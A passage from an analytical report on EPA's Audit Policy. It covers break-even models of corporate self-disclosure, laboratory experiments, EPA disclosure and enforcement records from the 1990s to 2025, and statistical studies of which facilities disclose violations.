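The left side is what the firm owes after disclosing, and the right side is the average cost of keeping quiet. Dividing the left side by *G* + *B* gives the break-even detection probability, above which disclosing costs the firm less on average. In the penalty example, full relief leaves a bill of $20,000 out of $120,000, so the break-even probability is about 17%. With 75% relief, the bill is $45,000 and the break-even probability rises to 37.5%. If EPA waives both the economic benefit and the whole gravity-based penalty, the firm owes nothing, so disclosing costs less on average however unlikely detection is.

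The break-even probability rises with the economic benefit, as the next table shows for a gravity-based penalty of $100,000.

| Economic benefit | Break-even probability, full relief | Break-even probability, 75% relief |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 26% |
| $20,000 | 17% | 37.5% |
| $200,000 | 67% | 75% |

A firm that saved $1,000 by not filing a report should disclose the lapse even if it thinks EPA is very unlikely to detect it, provided that the firm found it through an audit. A firm that saved $200,000 by delaying pollution controls should disclose only if it thinks EPA has at least a two-in-three chance of catching it.

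In this model, full relief leads firms to disclose only violations that they committed by mistake or when they thought detection less likely than they do now. The condition for disclosing under full relief, *B* ≤ *p* × (*G* + *B*), is the same as Becker's condition for obeying the law. If the detection probability in the example is below 17%, a calculating firm gains by breaking the law and then by staying silent. If it is above 17%, the firm would not have broken the law on purpose. Kaplow and Shavell's regulator could get deliberate violators to disclose too, by charging them less than they had gained, but EPA won't do that unless the gain is insignificant.

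The formula treats relief as certain, but a firm has to disclose before it knows whether EPA will grant relief. If the firm puts the chance of qualifying at 90%, it expects to pay $30,000 after disclosing, and the break-even probability rises from 17% to 25%. Because disclosing and staying silent are both gambles, a firm's dislike of risk doesn't clearly favor disclosure under EPA's policy, unlike in Kaplow and Shavell's model.

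The policy also gives the firm less reason to prevent accidents. If the detection probability is 50%, an accidental violation costs the firm $60,000 on average without the policy and $20,000 with it. Kaplow and Shavell's model avoids this problem by basing the sanction for confessing on the detection probability. EPA, however, offers the same discounts to a refinery that inspectors visit every year and a warehouse they have never visited.

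### Correcting in silence

A firm that finds a violation can also correct it and tell nobody. An inspector who visits after the repair will see working equipment and can learn of the violation only from old records or an employee. The repair therefore lowers the probability of detection and gives the firm less reason to disclose.

Suppose the repair costs $15,000, and the firm in the example has a 30% chance of detection while the violation continues and a 5% chance once it has stopped. If EPA finds the violation before the repair, the firm must pay both the repair cost and the penalty.

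| What the firm does | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the violation | 30% of ($120,000 + $15,000) | $40,500 |
| Corrects and discloses | $15,000 + $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Corrects in silence | $15,000 + 5% of $120,000 | $21,000 |

For the firm, disclosure is better than doing nothing, but silent correction is better than both. The break-even probability is still 17%, but the firm now compares it with the 5% chance of detection after the repair. A regulator that considered only the 30% chance of detection without a repair would wrongly expect the firm to disclose.

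A firm that corrects a violation without disclosing it still stops the pollution, but the public does not get the other benefits that disclosure would bring, namely the return of the economic benefit the firm gained from the violation, the cleanup of past damage, and a check that the repair worked. Judging the policy by the number of disclosures also misses these repairs, including any the firm made because the policy prompted it to start auditing.

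A firm can't secretly correct a missing report, however, because filing it late shows EPA the violation. The economic benefit of not filing is also usually tiny. Both facts favor disclosure, so the simple model predicts that the policy will draw many disclosures of paperwork violations and few of neglected pollution controls.

Private lawsuits, which EPA's relief doesn't stop, raise the cost of disclosure further. Suppose that publicity would cost the firm $100,000 in other suits, whether the news came from the firm or from EPA. Disclosing then costs $120,000, compared with $220,000 if EPA detects the violation, and the break-even probability of detection rises from 17% to 55%. Even if EPA waived its entire claim, that probability would have to be at least 45% for disclosure to save the firm money. This was the strongest argument for audit privilege, although it is much weaker for missing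 reports, which rarely injure anyone.

### Whether to audit at all

A violation can become more expensive to leave alone once the firm knows about it, because the law often punishes knowing violators more severely. If knowledge tripled the gravity-based penalty to $300,000, leaving the violation in the example uncorrected would cost $100,500 on average instead of $40,500. The firm would have a stronger reason to make the repair, but it could still do so for $21,000 without disclosing the violation.

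If the repair is expensive, the same rule gives the firm a reason not to audit. If the repair costs $100,000 and an unaudited violation has only a 15% chance of being detected, not auditing costs the firm $33,000 on average. After an audit, the firm's cheapest option is to correct the violation silently, at $106,000. Disclosing it would cost $120,000, and leaving it uncorrected would cost $126,000. A firm that suspects such a problem is therefore better off not auditing, even with the kind of penalty relief that EPA offers.

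Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, modeled a firm's decision to audit without assuming that firms are punished more for violations they knew about. In their model, a firm can correct a problem only after paying for an audit that reveals the problem. The audit also makes it easier for EPA to find any problem the firm leaves uncorrected. In their numerical example, the probability of detection is 30% after an audit and 15% without one.

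Suppose a leak does $30,000 worth of harm, so the public wants the firm to repair it if the repair costs less than that. A penalty of $100,000 gives a firm that has audited the right incentive, because its expected penalty is 30% of $100,000, or $30,000. But a firm that hasn't audited expects to pay only $15,000 for the same leak. If the repair costs $20,000, the firm is better off not knowing about the leak, even though the repair would prevent more harm than it costs. If the repair costs $50,000, the leak isn't worth repairing, and the audit only doubles the firm's expected penalty.

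Raising the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because no single penalty gives both firms the right incentive. At $200,000, a firm that hasn't audited expects to pay $30,000, which equals the harm from the leak. A firm that has audited expects to pay $60,000, so it would spend up to that much on a leak that does $30,000 of harm.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's solution is to charge $200,000 to a firm that did not audit and $100,000 to one that did, whether or not the firm corrected or disclosed what it found. Either firm then expects to pay $30,000, so auditing no longer makes a firm worse off. But EPA can't easily see how hard a firm looked, and every firm would claim to have looked hard. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore propose three things EPA can see and could use instead.

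One is how EPA found the violation. Among the firms that get caught in the example, 70% of those that audited are caught with a revealing document, compared with 20% of those that did not, so such a document is evidence that the firm audited. In the case of the leak, EPA could charge $40,000 if a revealing document led it to the violation and $240,000 if it found the violation without one. Both kinds of firm would again expect to pay $30,000. (The article puts the lower charge at one-third of the harm, but the arithmetic requires one and one-third.) Under this rule, an incriminating memo would reduce the firm's penalty, whereas a state privilege law would keep the same memo out of court.

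EPA could also treat disclosure as evidence of an audit, since in the model only a firm that has audited has anything to disclose. It would charge $30,000 for a disclosed leak and $200,000 for one it found itself. A firm that had audited and kept quiet would expect to pay $60,000, so it would disclose. Pfaff and Sanchirico doubt that this would work as well in practice, because a firm might confess minor violations to draw attention away from a serious one. They also think that others have exaggerated the savings on inspections, because EPA must keep enough inspectors to make its threat credible, and because some firms will sensibly decide that an audit isn't worth its cost and so have nothing to report.

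Their last proposal is to punish ignorance with a surcharge on any violation that a firm would have corrected if it had known about it. This reverses the usual rule in criminal law, where knowledge makes the offense worse. To apply the surcharge, EPA would need to know what each repair would have cost.

All three proposals require EPA to know how much an audit raises the chance of detection. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest asking industry for statistical evidence, since firms are the ones complaining about this effect. They also assume that EPA can set penalties as high as it needs to, but environmental statutes may limit penalties too much for that.

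EPA's policy rewards a firm for auditing only if the firm also corrects and discloses what it finds. A firm that does not audit faces no added penalty for that, and its violations are less likely to be detected than if it had audited. Under this model, the policy should produce some extra auditing, but less than the public would want, with the smallest increase among firms that expect to find problems that are expensive to correct.

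A firm may also disclose violations in the hope of gentler treatment later. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford 2008) models a regulator that is more lenient toward firms that have policed themselves, and it includes both accidental and deliberate violations. In the model, the prospect of leniency led firms to audit more and to correct and disclose more of their accidental violations. In some conditions, self-policing also went together with more deliberate compliance, but in others, which Stafford considers reasonable, firms policed themselves in place of complying deliberately. That would harm the environment if a firm earned a good reputation by disclosing paperwork errors and then took advantage of having fewer inspections.

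### Laboratory tests

In a laboratory, researchers can set the detection probability and see every violation, whereas real firms can hide theirs. Murphy and Stranlund tested the main predictions in an EPA-funded experiment with 180 students at the University of Massachusetts.

Each student chose how likely an "accident" would be, from 5% to 95%. A higher risk brought higher earnings. The computer then had a 60% chance of auditing the student and charged $2.50 for any accident it found, so an accident cost $1.50 on average. In six other versions of the game, the student could disclose an accident and pay a smaller fixed fine. In three of these, students learned for free whether they had had an accident. In the other three, they had to pay 20 cents to find out, which represented the cost of a self-audit. Every student played all seven versions for money, starting with the one that did not allow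 disclosure. The table gives the economists' estimates for the whole group of 180.

| Cost of discovery | Fine for a disclosed accident | Students choosing to disclose | Accidents | Audits | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure not possible | – | – | 92 | 108 | 55 |
| Free | $2.35 | 38 | 83 | 96 | 58 |
| Free | $1.50 | 79 | 91 | 82 | 72 |
| Free | $0.97 | 117 | 112 | 61 | 98 |
| $0.20 | $1.50 | 66 | 86 | 86 | 67 |
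| $0.20 | $0.97 | 94 | 99 | 73 | 83 |
| $0.20 | $0.60 | 134 | 119 | 51 | 109 |

The version with free discovery and a $1.50 fine matches Kaplow and Shavell's model, because the fine for reporting an accident equals the average cost of not reporting it. As they predicted, the number of accidents hardly changed and the number of audits fell, by about a quarter. As Malik predicted, the total number of fines rose, from 55 to 72, but only 29 of the 72 were for accidents that an audit had uncovered.

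The results were worse when discovery cost money. The regulator must then cut the fine for disclosure below the average fine for staying silent to persuade anyone to look for violations, and Innes showed in 2001 that this lower fine weakens the incentive to take care. Murphy and Stranlund calculated that a disclosure fine of $0.97 would just compensate a student for the 20-cent cost of discovery. With that fine, the number of accidents rose from 92 to 99, a marginally significant increase.

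The 20-cent charge also made students less likely to disclose. At a fine of $0.97, 117 of them disclosed when discovery was free and 94 when it was not. At $1.50, the numbers were 79 and 66. The charge was only 8% of the full fine, so a real audit that costs as much as the penalty it might avoid could discourage disclosure much more.

Deep discounts reduced care the most. A student who disclosed at $0.97 paid 39% of the full fine, close to the 37.5% that the firm in the penalty example pays with 75% relief. When discovery was free, a discount of that size raised accidents by 22% and cut audits by 43%. With full relief, the firm in the penalty example pays only 17% of the original bill, a deeper discount than any in the experiment.

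These results probably overstate how much EPA's discounts reduce care. A student who disclosed an accident only paid the fine, whereas a firm must also correct the violation and can't keep claiming relief for the same lapse. But the experiment left out some of the strongest reasons for a firm to keep quiet. Students couldn't correct an accident without disclosing it, paying to discover one didn't make an audit more likely, and nobody could sue them. They also faced a 60% chance of an audit, which is very high for a regulator that acknowledges it can't monitor everyone.

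The break-even probability was a rough guide to what individual students did. At the $2.35 fine, 38 students disclosed although silence was cheaper on average. At $0.97, 63 students stayed silent although disclosure was cheaper. Murphy and Stranlund suspect that the students' attitudes to risk differed, but did not measure them. Students playing for about $15 may not weigh risks as a company's lawyers would, but there is also no reason to expect every firm to switch to disclosure at exactly 17%.

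Friesen and Gangadharan (2012), in *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling*, tested whether people would confess when confessing cost more on average than staying silent. Their 115 participants at the University of Queensland, 90% of them undergraduates, played a similar game. The chance of an inspection was 50%, and the fine if an inspector found an accident was 15 Australian dollars, so hiding an accident cost $7.50 on average, while reporting it cost $12. Reporting was voluntary for 59 participants. The other 56 had to file a report in every round, so they could hide an accident only by stating that it had not happened.

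Participants reported 10% of their accidents when reporting was voluntary and 20% when it was compulsory. Almost half never reported an accident. Only five people reported all of theirs, and all five were in the compulsory group. The gap between the groups is significant at the 5% level in the regressions, but not quite in a simple comparison. Friesen and Gangadharan conclude that people are more reluctant to lie than to say nothing. In a separate task, participants paid themselves from an envelope of coins, and a third took more than they had earned. The gap was widest among this third, who reported 5% of their accidents when reporting was voluntary and 18% when it was compulsory.

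Because confessing cost more than silence, the experiment shows little about how people respond to a discount. It suggests that conscience alone won't produce many disclosures from firms below the break-even probability. It also suggests that conscience does less to encourage disclosure under an offer like EPA's, which a firm can ignore without lying, than under the compliance certificate that air permit holders must sign every year.

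Participants also took less care once they could report accidents, although the high cost of confessing should, if anything, have made them more careful. They chose the option that made an accident certain in 33% of the rounds with reporting, up from 23% of the rounds without it. The rounds without reporting always came first, so participants may have become bolder as they got used to the game.

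## What EPA's records show

The models and experiments suggest that the Audit Policy will draw many disclosures of missing reports but few of neglected pollution controls. EPA's records allow a rough check, because the agency has counted disclosures since the policy began and gave two economists its case files from the first years.

### How many firms use the policy

By October 1, 1999, less than four years after EPA issued the final policy, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. EPA called this use "widespread" in a passage that Pfaff and Sanchirico quote. In a newsletter marking the policy's 25th anniversary, EPA (2021) put the total for 1995 to 2020 at more than 10,000 entities and nearly 28,000 facilities. That total includes those that used the versions for small businesses and new owners.

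EPA received about 300 disclosures a year just before it launched eDisclosure in December 2015. The table gives yearly figures from the new system's first year onward, from EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026). Fiscal years run from October to September, and the disclosure counts include audit agreements with new owners.

| Fiscal year | Disclosures | Facilities covered | EPA inspections |
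|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 542 | 931 | 9,462 |
| 2017 | 546 | 1,062 | 8,868 |
| 2018 | 532 | 1,561 | 7,998 |
| 2019 | 635 | 1,901 | 8,173 |
| 2020 | 575 | 787 | 3,201 |
| 2021 | 665 | 755 | 3,305 |
| 2022 | 601 | 942 | 5,940 |
| 2023 | 599 | 878 | 7,802 |
| 2024 | 527 | 540 | 8,611 |
| 2025 | 538 | 957 | 8,296 |

Disclosures nearly doubled when EPA moved them online. Firms with pending EPCRA cases had to file again through the new system, which may have swelled the first year's figure, but the numbers stayed high for years afterwards. Disclosures probably rose because a firm with a missing chemical report could now get a notice of no penalty as soon as it certified the correction. The growth then stopped, and firms made 538 disclosures in 2025, almost the same number as in 2016 and 19% fewer than in 2021, the highest year.

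The number of facilities varies much more than the number of disclosures, because one company can disclose violations at hundreds of sites. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of facilities rose by 77% while the number of disclosures rose by 2%, so a few large companies probably account for most of the increase. Inspections fell by more than half in 2020, but disclosures did not fall in the next year. This doesn't show that inspections are irrelevant, because EPA did far more of its checking off-site in those years. Researchers have tested the effect of inspections better by following individual facilities.

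EPA had hoped to attract new owners with better terms, but few buyers take up the offer. New owners apply to EPA staff directly, so the yearly figures count them among the disclosures made outside eDisclosure. There were 43 such disclosures in 2016 and seven in 2025. The ten-year total was 178, or 3% of all disclosures. One agreement can cover many plants, so the number of agreements understates their importance.

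Some EPA staff think the policy reaches only some of the organizations it is meant for. In interviews for *Additional Internal Controls Would Improve the EPA's System for Electronic Disclosure* (2022), an evaluation by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, one employee said eDisclosure use was low for the number of organizations EPA regulates. Staff in two regional offices believed that typically only larger organizations with more expertise used it.

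When EPA reviewed the policy before the 2000 revision, it surveyed users, and 88% of those who answered said they would use the policy again. This suggests that EPA gave users the relief it had promised, which matters because firms can't enforce the policy in court. It doesn't show that the policy caused anyone to audit. The people who answered had already chosen to disclose, most of them had presumably received relief, and EPA could still inspect them. The survey also left out firms that read the terms and decided not to disclose.

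In the 1995 Price Waterhouse survey, which was not limited to companies that had disclosed violations, most companies with audit programs said they would expand them in return for penalty relief. But they were responding to a hypothetical offer, before EPA had issued its final policy, and saying yes did not commit them to anything. To test whether they followed through, researchers would need to know how many audits they carried out before and after 1995, and how many audits similar companies carried out without the offer. Neither survey collected that information.

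### What firms disclose

EPCRA, the law on chemical reporting, accounted for 55.3% of the violations that firms disclosed through eDisclosure from fiscal 2016 to 2020, according to EPA. Six other laws, including the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, made up the rest, and none accounted for more than 17%. The EPCRA share is hard to interpret without a comparison, because most violations overall might concern paperwork.

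Pfaff and Sanchirico made that comparison for the policy's early years. EPA gave them paper files on 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, which contained about 3,400 violations. They sorted each violation by hand into the categories EPA uses in ordinary enforcement. They compared the results with EPA's electronic records for the same years, which covered 17,338 administrative cases (decided within the agency) and 1,053 civil court cases.

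Failures to report, notify or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations and 17.0% of the violations that EPA pursued through ordinary enforcement. The next table compares disclosed violations with those in administrative cases for the six laws that cover nearly all the disclosures. The penalties are averages per violation, before any Audit Policy relief.

| Law | Share of disclosed violations | Share of administrative violations | Penalty, disclosed | Penalty, administrative |
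|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPCRA | 72.2% | 10.6% | $6,825 | $13,847 |
| Hazardous waste law | 9.4% | 13.3% | $468 | $20,537 |
| Toxic substances law | 6.8% | 8.0% | $9,672 | $40,522 |
| Clean Water Act | 6.6% | 26.3% | $1,320 | $12,912 |
| Pesticide law | 4.7% | 8.0% | $5,000 | $10,055 |
| Clean Air Act | 0.2% | 11.1% | $49,658 | $14,121 |

The gap is wider than the shares of each law suggest. Under the Clean Water Act, the most common violation in administrative cases was discharging pollutants into water without authorization. It made up 11% of all administrative violations, but hardly any firms disclosed it. Nearly all the Clean Water Act disclosures came under a different section, which covers oil spills and plans for preventing them.

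Pfaff and Sanchirico used the proposed penalty to measure how serious a violation was, because a missing report about a large store of poison can matter more than a slow leak of a mild chemical. The average proposed penalty was $5,674 for a disclosed violation, $17,800 for one in an administrative case and $527,236 for one in court. Disclosed violations drew lower penalties than administrative ones under every law in the table except the Clean Air Act, for which there were only four disclosed violations with usable penalties. The difference usually held within a single section of a law. For example, the average for failing to file the yearly report on toxic releases was $13,103 when the firm disclosed it and $19,845 in an administrative case. Missing chemical inventories were an exception, averaging $12,500 for disclosed violations and $7,244 for administrative ones.

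A few very large cases account for much of the total. The telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations at 314 facilities, of which 511 were failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid and 89 were missing spill plans for diesel fuel. Ten other telecommunications companies then reached agreements with EPA covering 1,300 violations at more than 400 facilities, again mostly failures to report. Because three cases accounted for 1,493 of the 3,400 violations in the files that Pfaff and Sanchirico studied, they repeated the comparison with only the first violation in each case. The pattern was weaker, but the two largest reporting categories still made up over 70% of the disclosures.

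The penalty comparison is less secure than the comparison of violation types. About half of EPA's ordinary records had no penalty amount. Pfaff and Sanchirico treated these amounts as missing after talking to EPA staff, but they report that their conclusion holds if the blanks are counted as zero. The proposed penalty also includes the firm's economic benefit from the violation, so it measures what the firm saved as well as the harm it risked. A missing form will therefore look minor by this measure even if firefighters badly needed the information. Both measures still support the conclusion that the typical violation disclosed in the 1990s was relatively minor.

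The mix of disclosed violations may have broadened since the 1990s, as EPCRA's share was 72% in the files from that decade and 55% in the later eDisclosure data. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a single case like GTE's can shift the earlier one by many points. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, EPA has acknowledged that the program has not realized its full potential to reduce pollution.

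### Why serious violations are rare among disclosures

Part of the gap comes from the policy's own rules. The exclusion for serious harm is probably not the main reason, because EPA has seldom refused relief on that ground. Refusals understate the exclusion's effect, since a firm that expects to be refused won't disclose. But the average administrative penalty was $17,800, so most of the violations in EPA's ordinary records were probably also far below the threshold for serious harm.

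The exclusion for required monitoring matters more. EPA's enforcement office told the Inspector General in 2022 that permit holders usually have to notify the permitting authority of unpermitted releases and that companies must immediately report large spills, so neither group is likely to use eDisclosure. These violations reach EPA through other channels and enter its ordinary records. Even if every firm had disclosed everything the policy allowed, Pfaff and Sanchirico would have found some gap between the disclosed violations and those in EPA's ordinary records.

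Discharging without a permit made up 6% of the violations in administrative cases but almost none of the disclosed ones. A plant with no permit has no permit conditions that require it to monitor itself, so it could have discovered the violation voluntarily and disclosed it.

The result also depends on the benchmark, EPA's ordinary cases, which reflect what its inspectors look for rather than everything firms do wrong. If missing reports are by far the most common violation in American industry, the disclosures may be closer to the true mix of violations than EPA's cases are. Pfaff and Sanchirico chose this benchmark because it indicates which violations regulators think are worth pursuing. Their comparison therefore shows that the policy brought in little of what EPA most wanted, but not that firms were hiding such violations.

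Money probably explains much of what remains. GTE's economic benefit from not reporting its batteries was $52,264, and EPA waived a gravity-based penalty of $2.38 million. By the break-even formula, disclosure was cheaper for GTE if it thought EPA had more than about a 2% chance of finding the violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico knew the economic benefit in only seven other disclosed cases. In five, it was 2% of the total penalty or less, and in the other two it was about one-third and two-thirds. This pattern fits the prediction that penalty relief leads firms to disclose violations that saved them very little. But eight cases are a small sample, and the files do not include firms that calculated a large economic benefit and chose not to disclose.

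Lawsuits have a similar effect. Pfaff and Sanchirico call the law complex and unsettled, but in their reading, private citizens generally can't sue over a reporting violation that the firm has corrected and disclosed, especially under EPCRA. They can still sue over the harm caused by illegal discharges into a river, even after the firm has stopped them.

They also considered whether firms might disclose trivial violations to draw attention away from serious ones, but their conversations with EPA staff were inconclusive. They suggested that EPA test this by announcing, in a few areas, that disclosure would not affect a firm's chance of inspection. If firms there disclosed fewer minor violations than firms elsewhere, some of the disclosures had been attempts to win leniency.

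Another possibility is that audits uncover many serious violations and firms repair them without telling EPA. Pfaff and Sanchirico think it possible, perhaps likely, that many audits never lead to a disclosure. EPA's records can't confirm this, because EPA receives no disclosure from either a firm that quietly repaired a leaking valve or a firm that never looked for one.

The files show that disclosures do not make up in volume for what they lack in seriousness. Only about 290 of the 3,400 disclosed violations fell outside the reporting categories, compared with nearly 14,000 of the roughly 16,700 violations from ordinary enforcement that EPA had classified by type.

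### How EPA checks what firms disclose

EPA had committed to screening Category 2 disclosures for crimes and imminent hazards within a few months of receiving them. At least 44% of the violations disclosed from 2016 to 2020 needed this screening, because they fell under laws other than EPCRA.

The EPA Office of Inspector General examined the screening between June 2021 and May 2022 and found that half of EPA's ten regions were not doing it. Region 4, in the Southeast, lacked the resources. Region 5, around the Great Lakes, had no staff assigned to screening and no access to the eDisclosure system, although it was one of only three regions with written procedures for eDisclosure. Region 6, which includes Texas and Louisiana, and Region 9, which includes California, believed headquarters was screening their disclosures, while headquarters thought the regions were doing it.

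The regions that did screen had no national guidance on what to look for. Even the three sets of written procedures did not explain how to judge whether a disclosure posed a risk of harm. EPA gave no regular training on the system. Regional staff had to keep checking it by hand because it did not alert them to new disclosures.

Because the policy excludes repeat violations, the evaluators also tried to count the organizations that had disclosed more than once. They could not, since EPA's data did not reliably separate one submission from another. EPA's statement that it found a corporate pattern of violations in less than 1% of cases is therefore less reassuring for the years since 2015 than for earlier years.

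The same doubt applies to the low number of refusals for serious harm, less than one for every 2,300 facilities. Until 2015 EPA staff handled each disclosure by correspondence, so the few refusals from that period suggest that firms seldom disclosed anything dangerous. Since then, a dangerous disclosure in half of the country's regions might have received only an automatic letter. The evaluators did not identify any case where this had happened, but they found that EPA had no way of knowing whether it had.

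EPA's enforcement office agreed with all four of the Inspector General's recommendations. It promised training by the end of September 2022, and national screening guidance, performance measures and a review of the system by the end of September 2023. Any improvements to the system would depend on available resources. The office added that eDisclosure isn't meant for crimes, and that EPA usually learns of hazardous releases by other routes. Those routes make a missed emergency less likely, but the argument doesn't cover slower dangers on the Inspector General's list, such as the continued sale of an unregistered pesticide or the falsification of drinking water data.

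The office also cited the rising number of submissions as a sign of the system's success. The Inspector General noted that EPA had no measure of whether the system improved compliance or health, and a count of submissions can't show that. The disclosure chart EPA published with its 2025 results still gives only the number of disclosures and facilities, not how much pollution the corrections prevented or how many firms received relief.

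### "Compliance First" and enforcement since 2025

On December 5, 2025, Craig Pritzlaff, then the acting head of EPA's enforcement office, sent staff a memorandum on what he called a "Compliance First" orientation. It tells them to "prioritize ensuring compliance when addressing potential noncompliance", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden*. According to Mondaq's *EPA Puts Compliance First*, a commentary for regulated companies, staff should begin every inspection or investigation by asking how the firm can comply most efficiently, economically and quickly. Enforcement remains available but is no longer the default response. The commentary compares the approach with "Find It and Fix It", a program at Pritzlaff's previous employer, the Texas environmental agency. That program offered oil and gas operators little or much lower risk of penalties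 if they complied quickly.

*EPA's "Compliance First" Orientation Offers Opportunity For Regulated Entities* (2026), an article by the law firm Butler Snow, describes the Audit Policy as the main tool EPA is promoting under this approach. The firm advises companies in Tennessee to improve their audit programs and make disclosures while the approach lasts.

How much enforcement has weakened is in dispute. EPA reports that it concluded 2,127 civil cases in fiscal 2025, the most in nine years, and assessed over $652 million in civil penalties. A single case, against the truck maker Hino Motors, accounted for 69% of the penalties. The fiscal year began in October 2024, so nearly four months of it fell under the Biden administration. Bogardus (2026), a reporter for E&E News, writes that former officials credit the previous administration with the results.

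Critics count enforcement differently. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), which tracks federal environmental data, found in *Making America Polluted Again* (2026) that enforcement fell in 2025 under almost all the laws that EPA administers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* counts cases from January 21 to November 30 of each year, which leaves out the weeks before the change of administration. By that count, EPA concluded more administrative cases in 2025 but with much lighter penalties, and it concluded a historically low number of cases in court.

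EPA's tables support part of the criticism. Civil court cases fell from 60 in fiscal 2024 to 49 in 2025, the lowest number in the ten years the tables cover and less than half the 2016 number. The total number of cases rose by 276, mostly because administrative compliance orders, which EPA counts separately from penalty orders, rose by 264. Penalty orders rose by only 23. More than 300 of the 2025 cases concerned the pipe inventories that water systems must submit under the lead rules.

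*EPA's Enforcement Report Press Release*, EDGI's annotated copy of the agency's announcement, objects that EPA has turned almost exclusively to administrative cases. By number, these already made up 96% of cases in 2016, compared with 98% in 2025. The loss of court cases still matters for deterrence, because the largest penalties arise in court. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's records from the 1990s, the average penalty per violation was about 30 times higher in court than in administrative cases.

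"Compliance First" could increase or reduce disclosures. EPA is advertising the policy, and companies may feel safer disclosing violations to an agency that says it wants quick corrections. But the reward for disclosing is avoiding a penalty. If EPA will settle most violations without a penalty even after its own inspectors find them, a firm gains little by coming forward first, and it gives up the chance that nobody will ever notice the violation. The best remaining reason to disclose is that a later administration may be stricter. That reason is stronger for missing reports, which EPA settles at once, than for Category 2 violations, which it leaves open.

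The latest count can't show which effect is stronger because it ends on September 30, 2025, two months before the memorandum. EPA counted 538 disclosures in fiscal 2025, 11 more than in fiscal 2024, which had the lowest total in the ten-year series. Disclosures therefore neither surged nor collapsed in the first months of the new administration. Fiscal 2026, the first year mostly under the memorandum, ended on September 30, 2026. EPA published each of its last seven sets of annual results between December and March.

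## Statistical studies of which firms disclose

EPA wanted the Audit Policy to make firms police themselves more than they otherwise would, but the way EPA introduced the policy makes it very hard to tell whether this happened.

### The missing comparison group

The policy's effect is hard to measure because EPA offered penalty relief to every firm in the country at the same time, so there is no comparison group of similar American firms that weren't offered it. Comparing firms' behavior before and after 1995 is a poor substitute, because about half the states passed their own audit laws around the same time, and any change could be due to those laws.

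Researchers also can't see most audits, because EPA doesn't require firms to say whether they have an audit program. Disclosures could rise without any increase in auditing if firms that had always audited began to report what they found. Firms can also audit more without disclosing anything, so Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, warns that disclosures alone aren't enough to judge a self-policing policy.

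A good study would compare how much firms audited, corrected and disclosed with and without an offer of relief. EPA could have made this possible by introducing the policy in a few regions first, or by promoting it to a random half of the plants in an industry. The state laws allow a weaker version of this comparison, because some states passed them and others didn't.

Michigan has the closest thing to a record of audits, because a facility there must notify the state before an audit if it wants immunity for what the audit finds. Evans, Liu and Stafford collected these notices from 1998 to 2003 for *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (2012). The notices record planned audits whether or not a disclosure followed, though a firm that doesn't want immunity can audit without filing one. They exist only because of the state's audit law, so they can't show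 how much firms audited before it.

The main studies therefore address the narrower question of how firms that use the Audit Policy differ from those that don't. This comparison can test the economists' prediction that firms disclose when they think EPA is likely to catch them.

### Inspections and the decision to disclose

Jodi Short, a sociologist at Berkeley, and Michael Toffel of Harvard Business School built a national data set on the Audit Policy for *Coerced Confessions* (2008). They found that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if regulators had recently taken one of several enforcement measures against them. An earlier version, *Turning Themselves In*, names three such measures: an inspection, an enforcement action, and an EPA initiative that narrowly targeted the facility for closer scrutiny.

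Many of these initiatives were compliance incentive programs, in which EPA invites an industry to audit itself and warns that firms that don't take part are more likely to be inspected. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) quotes a letter of this kind that urged small steel mills to use the Audit Policy before EPA and the states began to inspect such mills more often.

A letter like that threatens the firm but also makes it aware of the policy, so any disclosures that follow may be due as much to awareness as to the threat. EPA also has reason to send such letters to industries where it expects to find violations, and firms in those industries already have more to disclose.

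Short and Toffel argue that regulators must devote substantial enforcement resources to get firms to take part in self-policing. But in 2005, according to Toffel and Short, EPA expressed hope that self-policing would make formal investigations and enforcement unnecessary. If firms disclose mainly because they fear inspectors, EPA can't replace its inspectors with disclosures.

Stafford obtained EPA's list of the facilities that disclosed violations in 2001, which contained at least 1,158, and matched it with the agency's database of about 631,000 facilities subject to hazardous waste rules. She found 325 facilities in both. About 5 in every 10,000 hazardous waste facilities therefore disclosed a violation of some environmental law that year, while regulators detected violations at about 1 in 100.

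She then estimated how each characteristic of a facility changed its chance of disclosing, holding the others constant. The table starts from a facility that is typical on each measure, with no inspections in the previous five years and no audit law in its state. Each later row changes one characteristic. The numbers are rounded.

| Facility | Expected disclosers per 10,000 facilities in 2001 | Significant at the 5% level? |
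|---|---|---|
| Typical facility | 2 | – |
| Regulators inspected it at least once in the previous five years | 4 | Yes |
| Regulators inspected it in 2001 | 3 | No |
| It produces over 1,000 kg of hazardous waste a month | 17 | Yes |
| It has a permit under another environmental program | 6 | Yes |
| It treats, stores or disposes of hazardous waste | 1 | Yes |
| Its state grants audit immunity | 4 | Yes |
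| Its state has a self-policing policy | 3 | Yes |
| Its state grants audit privilege | 2 | No |

Facilities that regulators had visited at least once in five years were about twice as likely to disclose as those they had not visited, which made up 89% of the total. But disclosure was so rare that, even if the visits caused the whole difference, regulators would have to visit about 5,000 of the unvisited facilities to gain one more discloser a year. In 2001 they found violations at about a third of the facilities they inspected. At that rate, 5,000 visits would uncover violations at more than 1,600 facilities. The true number would be lower, because inspectors choose sites where they expect violations, but it would still be far higher than the number of extra disclosures.

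Some of Stafford's other results fit less well with the idea that fear of inspection drives disclosure. Facilities that regulators inspected in 2001, or caught in a violation that year, were not significantly more likely to disclose in 2001. The policy's rules may explain part of this, because a firm generally cannot get relief at a site once an inspection there has begun. The number of inspections in a state, relative to its number of facilities, also had no clear effect, although firms should fear inspection more where inspections are more common. Facilities that treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste are among the most heavily inspected, yet they disclosed less than others. Stafford suggests that these closely regulated sites may have fewer accidental violations left to discover.

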